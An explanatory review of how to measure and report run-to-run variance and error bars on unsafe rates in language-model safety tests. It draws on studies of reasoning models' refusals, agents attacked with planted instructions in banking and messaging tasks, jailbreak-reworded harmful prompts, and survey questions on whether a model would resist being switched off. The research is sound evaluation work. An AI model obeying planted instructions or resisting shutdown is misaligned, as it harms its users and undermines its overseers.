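The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all with reasoning. Variance made up a larger share of the errors on questions with longer average reasoning. Those questions were also harder, as the researchers note, so the pattern could reflect difficulty as much as reasoning.

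To separate the two, they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher incoherence and nearly the same accuracy. This comparison removes the difference in difficulty, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the inconsistency. A model that is evenly split between two answers may write more before it picks one. Another of their results supports this caution. Incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4 when they raised the reasoning budget, the setting for how much a model should think.

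Most of this evidence, including all of the comparison between long and short attempts, comes from science and general-knowledge questions and software repair. The safety part used Model-Written Evals, a collection of questions about how a model says it would behave, such as whether it would resist being switched off or accept a change to its goals. It includes no requests for harmful help.

In the multiple-choice version, incoherence again grew with reasoning length, but the results were noisy and the team left out question sets without a noticeable trend. They also show one question about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. They chose it because it was among the most variable in the collection.

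For the open-ended version, the team converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how spread out the embeddings were. The spread mostly increased with longer reasoning. But two refusals with different wording also differ on this measure, so a larger spread doesn't necessarily mean that safety outcomes varied more. All the comparisons are between longer and shorter reasoning, so they don't show what happens when a user turns thinking off.

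### Refusals that look settled from the start

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The study tested four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful requests, most of them reworded to get past a model's training, and several thousand harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

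The team first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using only the network's internal state at the first token of the reasoning trace. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and the prompts. This is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would give 0.5. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the network's internal state.

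In the second experiment, they sampled eight reasoning traces per prompt and kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each one. They then sampled eight final answers from each version. They measured how much the answers varied by averaging 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight. This average would be 0.875 if every answer were a coin toss. It was below 0.2 when only the first 20% of the trace was kept, and it fell further with longer pieces. After correcting for the small sample of eight, two answers from the same 20% piece disagreed at most about 11% of the time.

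Ri and colleagues also looked for traces in which the model turned from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained such a turn. When they sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each turn, 71% to 92% of the turns made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. They conclude that the reasoning mostly follows a course set early, even where the text reads like deliberation.

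### How far the findings conflict

The probe result is compatible with frequent disagreement between reruns, because the probe ranks different prompts against each other. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. A probe that predicted these probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of 0.90, well within the range that Ri and colleagues found. Yet two runs on the same prompt would agree only 82% of the time, and the share of variance fixed at reading time would be 0.64. The last two figures are close to those Jia and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B with thinking.

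The experiment with shortened traces keeps the beginning of the reasoning fixed, whereas an ordinary rerun starts a new trace. If four of a prompt's eight traces always led to refusal and the other four always led to compliance, Ri and colleagues' measure would be zero, but the model's p_i would still be 0.5 and two fresh runs would disagree half the time.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) report such prompts in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They sampled five traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then five answers from each completed trace. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning. In all four, the answers varied less once the trace was fixed, and with GPT-OSS-20B the outcome was then almost certain.

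Part of that drop is a statistical artefact. The standard deviation of five answers is lower on average than that of 25, so some drop would appear even if the traces made no difference. On a prompt with even odds, the standard deviation would average about 0.43 for five answers and 0.49 for 25. But each model also had prompts where the outcomes were split almost evenly overall and nearly identical within each trace, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in 25 answers.

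For 32 such prompts on each of two models, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the first sentence of a reasoning trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model regenerate the rest each time. For the DeepSeek model based on Llama, the first sentence often determined the outcome. When asked how to commit identity theft, it complied in nearly all of 15 continuations if its reasoning opened with the model "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused every time if it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually over the trace.

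An outcome can be settled very early in the reasoning and still vary from run to run, because the model may sample a different first sentence each time. The size of an error bar doesn't depend on whether the first sentence or the last one decided the outcome.

Jia and colleagues also cut traces short, and outcomes in their banking tasks seem to settle much more slowly than Ri and colleagues found. The first 30% of the reasoning fixed only 36% of the variance left open at reading time, rising to 55% at the halfway point and 62% at 70%. But these figures cover only states whose reruns had disagreed, while the average from Ri and colleagues includes all the prompts that never vary.

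The two can be put on roughly the same scale. In banking, reading the planted instruction accounted for 66% of the variance, and the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of what remained, for a total of 78%. The other 22% corresponds to about 0.18 on Ri and colleagues' measure, below their ceiling of 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.26 for the Slack tasks. Most of the disagreement about timing therefore comes from which prompts each team counted.

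Ri and colleagues' method may miss some later changes in the model's answer. Jia and colleagues made the model continue reasoning from the cut, but Ri and colleagues describe sampling final answers from each shortened trace, which suggests that the model answered without finishing its reasoning. If so, their experiment shows how strongly the model favored one outcome at 20% of the trace, but not how often the other 80% would have changed its answer.

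The tasks also differ. The purpose of a harmful request is usually clear from its wording, and safety training includes many examples of refusing such requests. A planted instruction may be for an ordinary bank transfer, so the agent has to work out whether its user wants one. It is plausible that models decide how to respond to harmful requests sooner and more consistently, and that thinking increases variance less for those requests.

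Neither Ri and colleagues nor Yamaguchi and colleagues compared how often reruns agree with thinking on and off, so neither measured how much thinking increases run-to-run variance. The fourfold rise in within-prompt variance comes from Qwen3-8B with planted instructions and may not hold for a list of harmful requests. Measuring the change there would take several runs of the same list in each mode, with the same sampling settings throughout.

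## How far can a whole test score move between runs, and what does that spread leave out?

When Jia and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with thinking on 117 banking states, two runs disagreed on 20 of them, or about 17%. The attack success rate moved much less than 17 points because some states went from safe to unsafe while others went the opposite way. When two runs disagree on 20 states, the number of successful attacks typically differs by only about four, or a little over 3 points.

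### From one prompt to a whole test

Suppose a test has n prompts and a tester runs it once. The label for prompt i has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i). If the model answers each prompt independently, the variances of the labels add up. The score is the sum of the labels divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². With W for the within-prompt variance, the variance of the score over reruns is

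$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)=\frac{W}{n}$$

The run-to-run spread is the square root of this variance. If the tester samples K answers per prompt and averages them, the variance falls to W/(nK), so four answers per prompt halve the spread.

All of this assumes the same list of prompts every time. With a new list of similar requests, the score would also depend on how many dangerous prompts happened to be on it. Let B be the between-prompt variance. A prompt's average over K answers then differs from the overall unsafe rate for two reasons. Its p_i is higher or lower than average, which contributes B, and K answers only estimate that p_i, which contributes W/K. Averaging over n independently chosen prompts divides the total by n:

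$$\frac{B+W/K}{n}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error for new prompts of the same kind. Latif and colleagues split the variance of their unsafe rates in the same way, and note that a larger K shrinks only the second term.

With one answer per prompt, the numerator is the total variance p̄(1 − p̄), so the standard error of a single run depends only on the overall unsafe rate p̄ and the number of prompts. Two models with the same overall unsafe rate on the same test therefore have the same standard error, even if one always fails on the same few prompts and the other fails unpredictably on many.

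### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from generating different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from using a different but equally good set of questions. Their variances add up to the variance of the total noise, as in the formula above.

Repeating a test can measure only prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same questions. In Wang's example, two models that never change their answers get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. The second model would score higher on every rerun, but either score could easily shift by five on a new set of 100 questions, so the lead is not good evidence that the second model is better in general.

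Sometimes only prediction noise matters. Wang mentions a driving theory test with published questions, where a learner needs to know exactly those questions, and a famous open problem, where one success is enough. Similarly, a safety team might want to know only whether an update changed its product's answers to a fixed list of requests that the product must never fulfil. But most safety tests have a wider purpose. A published set of 440 harmful requests stands in for the requests that people will send, so its error bar should include data noise.

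Researchers sometimes report only prediction noise. Wang criticizes the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on fewer than 100 tasks, because they reflect only the variation between runs. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks could easily matter more than the randomness in the answers.

A longer list of prompts reduces data noise, because the number of prompts, n, divides both terms of the formula. Wang describes this noise as irreducible, which is true only for a fixed set of prompts, where no number of reruns will reduce it.

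### Two models with the same unsafe rate

In a hypothetical test of 400 prompts, two models are both unsafe 9% of the time on average. The instruct model always fails on 8% of the prompts and fails half the time on another 2%. The thinking model always fails on 2% and fails half the time on another 14%. Both always refuse the other prompts.

| | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that always fail | 32 | 8 |
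| Prompts that fail half the time | 8 | 56 |
| Average unsafe rate | 9% | 9% |
| Within-prompt variance (W) | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| Between-prompt variance (B) | 0.0769 | 0.0469 |
| Run-to-run spread | 0.35 points | 0.94 points |
| Standard error, one answer per prompt | 1.43 points | 1.43 points |
| Standard error, ten answers per prompt | 1.39 points | 1.12 points |

Prompts that fail half the time have a variance of 0.25, so W for the thinking model is 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.035. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a run-to-run spread of 0.94 points. The instruct model's spread is just over a third of that.

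The spread between reruns understates the error in the instruct model's score, because nearly all of that model's noise is data noise, which doesn't show up in reruns. The standard error of a single run is four times as large as the spread. A tester who used the spread as the error bar would conclude that the instruct model's 9% was accurate to within a fraction of a point. The tester would also conclude that the thinking model's score was much less certain, although both models have exactly the same single-run standard error.

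Sampling ten answers per prompt lowers the thinking model's standard error by 0.31 points but the instruct model's by only 0.04, because 94% of the instruct model's variance lies between prompts. Further sampling would help little, since even unlimited answers per prompt would leave standard errors of 1.08 points for the thinking model and 1.39 for the instruct model.

Testers learn more from an answer to a new prompt than from another answer to one they have already used. For the thinking model, 4,000 answers to the 400 prompts are about as informative as single answers to 650 different prompts. But good prompts take work to write and check, and testers who want results comparable with other papers have to use the standard list.

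The example somewhat exaggerates the measured difference between the two modes. In the example, within-prompt variance is seven times as high for the thinking model, whereas Jia and colleagues found an almost fourfold rise for Qwen3-8B across all their task groups.

Since W can't exceed p̄(1 − p̄), the standard error of a single run is the largest run-to-run spread that independent answers can produce. For 400 prompts and an unsafe rate of 9%, that maximum is 1.43 points. If scores vary by clearly more than that over many reruns, something other than independent sampling must be changing between runs.

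### Measuring the two parts

The standard deviation of scores from a handful of runs is a very rough estimate of run-to-run spread. If a test has 100 prompts that each fail half the time, the true standard deviation is 5 points, but the standard deviation calculated from five runs could easily be anywhere from about 1.7 to 8.3 points.

The labels for individual prompts give a much better estimate of the spread from the same five runs. The tester calculates the variance of the five labels for each prompt, dividing by four instead of five to correct for the small sample, then averages these variances and divides by the number of prompts. In the example, the resulting estimate would usually be within 0.2 points of the true spread. Wang simulated this case and found that variance estimates based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of those based on the labels.

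The between-prompt variance needs a correction too. If a tester averages five answers per prompt and then measures the variance of those averages, the result includes prediction noise of W/5, which has to be subtracted. Adding prompts doesn't remove this error, because every prompt has it. In one experiment, Wang measured the data noise in the difference between two models on a mathematics test, and skipping the correction left an error of about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

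Both estimates need at least two answers per prompt. When published safety results include only one answer per prompt, readers can calculate the total standard error but not how much of it came from sampling.

### Spreads in a safety test

The best available figures for a safety test come from the agent experiments of Jia and colleagues, who report a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.5 to 3.4 points in the attack success rate. They describe the overall rate as stable, unlike the labels of individual tasks.

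They don't break this range down by task group in the text, but we can estimate it from their agreement rates. The within-prompt variance is half the average rate at which two runs disagree. The table gives the resulting spreads for Qwen3-8B in points, next to the standard error of a single run if we treat the states as independent draws. The first figure in each pair is without thinking and the second is with thinking.

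| Tasks | States | Run-to-run spread | Single-run standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 117 | 1.5 → 2.7 | 4.5 → 4.5 |
| Slack messages | 95 | 1.9 → 3.5 | 4.3 → 4.8 |
| Office work | 202 | 0.5 → 1.2 | 1.9 → 1.7 |
| Travel | 107 | 1.5 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 4.8 |

As in the 400-prompt example, the spread between runs rises sharply with thinking, while the single-run standard error hardly changes. Without thinking, the standard error is two to four times the spread, so reruns alone would make the scores look more precise than they are. With thinking, the spread reflects more of the uncertainty, particularly in the travel tasks.

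The highest spread in the table, 3.9 points, is slightly above the range that Jia and colleagues report. They had only four reruns per state with thinking on, and four labels vary less around their own average than around the true p_i. If they redrew runs from those labels without a correction, they would have underestimated the variance by a quarter, and a spread of 3.9 points would have come out as about 3.4.

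Spreads of this size can hide a real effect of thinking. In the travel tasks, thinking lowered the attack success rate by 4.6 points, but when Jia and colleagues simulated comparisons with one run per mode, 14% showed an increase. In the banking tasks, where thinking lowered the rate by 22.9 points, the simulated comparisons almost never showed an increase.

Unsafe rates in these tasks are high, mostly between 38% and 78%. An ordinary list of harmful requests with an unsafe rate near 10% has a lower maximum spread. If answers to 320 such prompts are independent, the spread can't exceed 1.7 points, with or without thinking.

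### Thirty runs of the same reasoning test

Researchers have measured run-to-run spread more thoroughly in capability tests, where the score is the share of correct answers. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each test 30 times. It compared 12 models and, separately, 10 strategies for using a single model, such as having it explore several lines of reasoning and pick the best. The six tasks included arithmetic puzzles, programming and questions that require combining facts from several documents.

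The distributions of scores overlapped considerably. On HotpotQA, which tests combining facts, the best strategy outscored the next best in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model outscored the next best in 88%. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with equal spreads, a 77% win rate means the two strategies' averages are only about one run-to-run standard deviation apart. A researcher who ran each strategy once would rank those two in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time.

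Potamitis and colleagues also found that, after 30 runs, the 95% interval for the average score was less than two points wide in the median case. This implies a run-to-run standard deviation of under about 2.8 points, similar to the figures for the agent safety tests. But they calculated the intervals by resampling runs, not questions, so the intervals include only what Wang calls prediction noise and show which system is better only on those particular questions.

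The team also divided the variance of the individual question scores among several causes. Shifts that affected a whole run accounted for only about 1%. Roughly a quarter remained after accounting for the task, the system, the question and how each system did on each question. Much of this remainder is probably prediction noise, since it includes any differences between a system's repeated answers to the same question. Those differences largely cancel out in an average over many questions, so a system can be erratic on single questions and still have a fairly stable score.

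Potamitis and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread, and in some cases the scores varied more than at 0.7. They conclude that random token choice can't be the main cause, and suggest server-side variation and randomness in the strategies themselves as causes. Their finding may not hold for refusals, because in Larsen's test all four models changed their response to a harmful request much less often at temperature 0 than at 1.

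The other experiment varied how much effort three reasoning models put into each question, with ten runs per setting. The models wrote more tokens at higher settings, but the spread of their scores did not change. Turning thinking off could still change the spread, since these models reasoned in every setting.

### Why small mathematics tests move so much

The largest spreads come from capability tests with very few questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics tests, two of which have only 30 and 40 questions.

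The paper describes standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper end of that range can't be a standard deviation if the answers were independent, because the standard deviation of a 30-question score could then be at most 9.1 points. It is more likely the difference between the best and worst of the 20 runs. A 15-point difference over 20 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points, which is close to the 4.8 points in the paper's later results table for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that averaged 28.7% on the 30 questions of AIME'24 over ten seeds.

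On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same model scored 84.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The difference comes partly from the number of questions and partly from the higher score, which leaves fewer questions that the model gets right in some runs and wrong in others. But the 0.3 is based on three seeds, and with so few runs, a true standard deviation of 1 point could easily be measured as anything from 0.2 to 1.9.

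For AIME'24, which has 30 questions, the variance formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for a single run at 28.7% accuracy. This combines 4.8 points of prediction noise and 6.7 points of data noise, whose variances add (8.3² is roughly 4.8² + 6.7²). Averaging ten runs, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for such tests, reduces the prediction noise to 1.5 points but leaves the data noise unchanged.

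The following year's competition, AIME'25, provides a rough check because it has 30 new questions. The same DeepSeek model averaged 22.3% on it over ten seeds, 6.4 points lower than on the 2024 test. That drop is far too large to be prediction noise, but data noise could easily produce it. The new test may also be harder, as Hochlehnert and colleagues believe. They attribute the larger drops of some models trained with reinforcement learning to overfitting, or training that fits older test questions too closely. Repeating the 2024 test would not have revealed the drop, whatever its cause.

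Accounting for prediction noise cast doubt on several published improvements. The reported gains for the Open-RS models, which started from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, were 10 to 15 points on mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten seeds on AIME'24, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original DeepSeek model. They found no statistically significant improvement.

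The independence assumption also fails in one of their results. A small Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 12.0% on MATH500, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three seeds. If the answers to the 500 questions were independent, the standard deviation at that accuracy would be at most 1.5 points. The observed value is more than four times as high, which is too large a difference to explain by sampling error in three runs, so something must have affected many answers in the same run.

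Reruns on one machine also miss any effect of the machine itself. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24, even after averaging several seeds. Some of this was chance. If each cluster's result averaged ten seeds, as in most of their experiments, the highest and lowest of the five would differ by more than 4 points on average even with no hardware effect. An 8-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but it was the largest of several comparisons, so the size of the hardware effect remains uncertain.

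### The same safety test with opposite results

Latif and colleagues ran into this problem in a safety test. Besides comparing thinking modes, they had tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer with further training. They trained one version with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to each prompt and favours the better ones. They then tested the original and the GRPO version on 200 harmful prompts at temperature 0, with one answer per prompt. Both versions reason before they answer, so this test did not compare thinking and instruct models.

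In the first evaluation, the original model gave 14 unsafe responses and the GRPO version gave 20, so training seemed to have raised the unsafe rate by 3.0 points. When the team evaluated the same saved models again with the same recorded settings, the GRPO version's unsafe rate was 5.5 points lower than the original's. The difference between two of their other trained versions kept its direction but shrank from 7.0 points to 2.5.

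The results differed between the two evaluations because the responses changed, not because the judge labeled them inconsistently. Latif and colleagues had the judge relabel the saved responses from the second evaluation five times, and about 99% got the same label every time. With the majority labels, the GRPO version was still 4.5 points safer than the original. At most 1% of the responses were identical in the two evaluations, and the others typically diverged after the first 400 to 500 characters. The team considers this the usual pattern when rounding in a different batch changes a single token.

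At least 17 of the 400 labels (more than 4%) must have changed for the difference to move by 8.5 points. In Kadadekar's test of how batching affects refusals at temperature 0, the highest rate of change among 15 models was 2.39%. VibeThinker's long reasoning traces may give a small rounding difference more chances to change the outcome.

The swing is still surprisingly large. If prediction noise were the only uncertainty in these unsafe rates, the change in the difference from one evaluation to the next would have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. The observed change was more than twice that. It may have been bad luck, and it stands out partly because the team reported it for being so striking. But something unrecorded may also have changed between the two evaluations.

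Latif and colleagues responded by sampling eight answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 for their main results. The GRPO version's unsafe rate was then 0.2 points below the original's, with a 95% interval from 1.9 points lower to 1.6 points higher.

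## How should the error bar on an unsafe rate be computed and reported?

A tester can use the same labelled answers to estimate several quantities for a model, and each has its own error bar. The tester therefore has to choose which quantity to estimate before choosing a formula for the error bar.

### What the rate should estimate

The run-to-run spread can serve as the error bar on an average unsafe rate if the rate describes only the exact prompts in the test. If the rate is meant to describe similar prompts that people might send, the error bar also has to include the variation from the choice of prompts.

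Neither average measures the risk from a user who keeps asking until the model complies. For prompt i, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in K tries is 1 − (1 − p_i)^K, and the tester averages this over the prompts. In the earlier example of two models with a 9% unsafe rate on 400 prompts, the instruct model always fails on 32 prompts and fails half the time on 8, while the thinking model always fails on 8 and fails half the time on 56. The average chance of an unsafe answer is therefore the same for both models with one try but differs with more.

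| Tries per prompt (K) | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 16.0% |

A persistent user can get harmful help with about 64 of the requests from the thinking model, compared with 40 from the instruct model. Large within-prompt variance can be a safety finding in itself, and reporting only the two equal unsafe rates of 9% would hide it. A developer could also use the variance to make a product safer. If the product sampled ten answers to each prompt and reliably showed the user the safest, the unsafe rate would fall to 2% for the thinking model but only to 8% for the instruct model.

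One run can't provide the figure for repeated tries, because it records a single answer per prompt. If a tester has m answers to a prompt and c of them are unsafe, an unbiased estimate is the chance that K answers picked at random from the m include an unsafe one:

$$1-\binom{m-c}{K}\Big/\binom{m}{K}$$

If one of eight sampled answers is unsafe, the estimated chance of at least one unsafe answer in four tries is 50%. Substituting the observed rate of 1/8 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^K, with K = 4, gives 41%. This shortcut underestimates the chance on average.

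The overall unsafe rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B on 100 prompts each from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench and found unsafe rates of 8.3% and 22.6%, or 15.4% overall. In their comparison of thinking modes, about 73% of the prompts came from AILuminate. With that mix, the same two rates would average 12.1%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a widely used guide to the statistics of model testing, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen collection. This is an idealization, because nobody drew the standard safety prompts at random from real users' requests. The error bar describes what might have happened if the same people had written another set of prompts in the same way, and real requests could differ from both sets.

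### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

If a run on 400 prompts produces 3 unsafe answers, the rate is 0.75% and the standard error is 0.43 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate, from −0.10% to 1.60%.

The interval's lower end can be negative, which is impossible for an unsafe rate, but a bigger problem is that its upper end is too low. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so a run that has too few failures by chance also gets too small a standard error. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 1% and the test has 100 prompts. About 37% of runs will contain no unsafe answers, and their intervals will run from 0% to 0%. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 63% of runs.

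The Wilson interval largely fixes this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate p instead of from the observed rate p̂. It includes every p that satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

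For 3 unsafe answers in 400, the Wilson interval is 0.26% to 2.2%. It extends further above the observed rate of 0.75% than below it because a model with a fairly high true rate can still give very few unsafe answers. For example, a model with a true rate of 2% would give three or fewer in about 4% of runs.

With 100 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate in 92% of runs. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, contains it in 98%. Its coverage never falls below 95% for independent answers, but the interval is usually wider than Wilson's. For 3 unsafe answers in 400, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.15% to 2.2%.

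Latif and colleagues used Wilson intervals where they had one answer per prompt. They also happened to test one OLMo checkpoint, the Instruct model after its imitation stage, twice at temperature 0. Its unsafe rate on 436 SORRY-Bench prompts was 3.0% in one run and 3.9% in the other, a difference of four answers. The Wilson interval around the lower rate, 1.8% to 5.0%, includes the higher one. The researchers published both rates to indicate run-to-run variation.

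### What a perfect score leaves open

If a test finds no unsafe answers, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit. When the true rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all safe is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A perfect score on 400 prompts is therefore still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided Wilson interval for the same result goes up to 0.95%.

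Repeated runs can make a perfect score look more certain than it is. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces R1-ALT, a set of DeepSeek reasoning models retrained to assess whether a request is harmful before working on it. The 14-billion-parameter version, for example, complied with none of 100 prompts based on well-known jailbreaks in any of five runs, and the paper's table lists this result as 0.0 ± 0.0.

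The 500 safe answers to these 100 prompts limit the model's average unsafe rate on them to about 0.6%, though the rate may not be zero. For other prompts of the same kind, the limit is still about 3%. If the model always failed on 3% of all such prompts, there would be a 5% chance that none of them was among the 100, and repeating the test on the same prompts would never reveal them.

### Ten answers to one prompt are not ten prompts

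If a tester samples ten answers to each of the 400 prompts in the example and treats the 4,000 labels as independent, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.45 points. The earlier calculation for prompts like these gave 1.39 points for the instruct model and 1.12 for the thinking model.

The naive formula fails because answers to the same prompt tend to get the same label. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. If s_{i,c} is the score of answer i to prompt c, s̄ the average score and N the total number of answers, then Miller gives the clustered standard error as

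$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{naive}}^2+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

The added term multiplies the deviations of every pair of answers to the same prompt. When the answers are unrelated, these products roughly cancel and the naive error is correct. When all ten answers to a prompt always agree, they count as a single observation.

To calculate the standard error more easily, the tester adds up the deviations of each prompt's answers from s̄ and squares each prompt's total. The tester then sums these squares, takes the square root, and divides it by N. In the example, each unsafe answer deviates from the 9% average by 0.91, so a prompt with ten unsafe answers has a total deviation of 9.1 and contributes 82.8 to the sum. If the ten answers were treated as independent, they would contribute only 8.3.

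If every prompt has the same number of answers, the tester can also average the labels for each prompt and treat the 400 averages as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of 400. Applying the formula for 0-or-1 scores to these averages would overstate the standard error. It would give 1.43 points for both models, the same as with only one answer per prompt. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used this formula for fractional scores.

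Clustering also matters when the prompts themselves are related. Miller measured its effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found a clustered standard error three times the naive one. The clustered error was 1.9 times the naive one on a mathematics test that repeats each question in ten languages, and 10% larger on RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage than DROP. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, attributes the threefold figure to repeated sampling of the same question, but Miller's comparison concerns different questions about shared passages. The ratios of 2.5 and 3.1 in the 400-prompt example are close to Miller's threefold figure only by coincidence.

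Safety tests contain related prompts too. Four of the six harmfulness tests that In and colleagues used come from one collection of 100 requests. One test uses the requests in plain form, and the other three each apply a different jailbreak method. These four tests have 364 prompts in total, but at most 100 different requests. Latif and colleagues reworded the SORRY-Bench prompts in 20 styles, which multiplies the number of prompts by 20 without adding new requests. In both cases, the cluster should be the underlying request.

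Whether to cluster by topic is less obvious. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of 44 categories of harm. If those categories are all the harms a tester cares about, a different sample would change only the prompts within them. If they are examples from a longer list, each category is a cluster, and the test has only 44 clusters.

### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Sampling at temperature 0 makes answers to the same prompt nearly always agree, but Miller advises against using it to shrink the error bar unless temperature 0 is the setting of interest. In his simple example with one-word answers, the p_i at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, each prompt always gets its more likely answer, so every p_i becomes 0 or 1 and the variance rises to 1/4. This turns randomness within prompts into variation between prompts, which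 sampling more answers per prompt cannot reduce.

The average can change as well. If the p_i are spread evenly between one-third and 1, the average is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0.

For questions with one-word answers, a tester can eliminate the noise within prompts by reading p_i directly from the model's token probabilities. This doesn't work for a thinking model, because p_i depends on all the traces it might write. The tester has to sample several answers per prompt instead, and Miller recommends sampling enough that W/K, the within-prompt variance divided by the number of answers per prompt, is small compared with the between-prompt variance. If the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per prompt reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

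### Resampling the prompts

A bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. It treats the prompts in the test as a stand-in for all the prompts that the tester might have chosen and draws new test sets from them. Latif and colleagues did this for their main results on VibeThinker-3B, with 200 prompts and eight answers per prompt. For a single unsafe rate, the steps are:

1. Average the eight labels for each prompt.
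2. Draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all. All eight answers stay with their prompt.
3. Calculate the average unsafe rate of the 200 drawn prompts.
4. Repeat the draw 5,000 times.
5. Sort the 5,000 rates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

The tester should redraw whole prompts without also redrawing the answers within each one. Each prompt's average of eight labels already includes the random variation from sampling, so redrawing the answers would count most of that variation twice.

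VibeThinker-3B gave 247 unsafe responses out of 1,600. The standard error would be 0.9 percentage points if the responses were independent, and 2.6 points if all eight responses to each prompt agreed. The correct value lies between the two, and a bootstrap can estimate it by resampling prompts and keeping each prompt's responses together.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, because the clustered formula gives nearly the same result. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the chance of an unsafe answer in four tries, estimated from eight, or an average in which some prompts have fewer answers because traces ran past the length limit.

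Testers can use evalci, a free Python library by Chandrahas, instead of programming these calculations themselves. It takes a table with one row per answer, listing the prompt, model, score and sample number. It calculates Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which Chandrahas checked against an established statistics package, and has a separate function that resamples whole clusters. The user still has to choose the right function, because the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent answers.

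### Small tests

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Safety tests often have too few prompts for this approximation to be accurate. When the unsafe rate is low, the accuracy depends mainly on the number of failing prompts, so even 400 prompts are too few if only 3 fail.

The bootstrap has the same weakness. For 3 unsafe answers in 400, its interval is about 0% to 1.75%, which again ends too low. With no unsafe answers, every resampled test would also have none, and the interval would be 0% to 0%.

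With one answer per prompt, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are better choices. A Bayesian interval is another option. Before the test, the tester chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true rate, and then updates it with the results. If the prior makes all rates equally likely, 3 failures in 400 give a 95% interval of 0.27% to 2.2%, almost the same as Wilson's.

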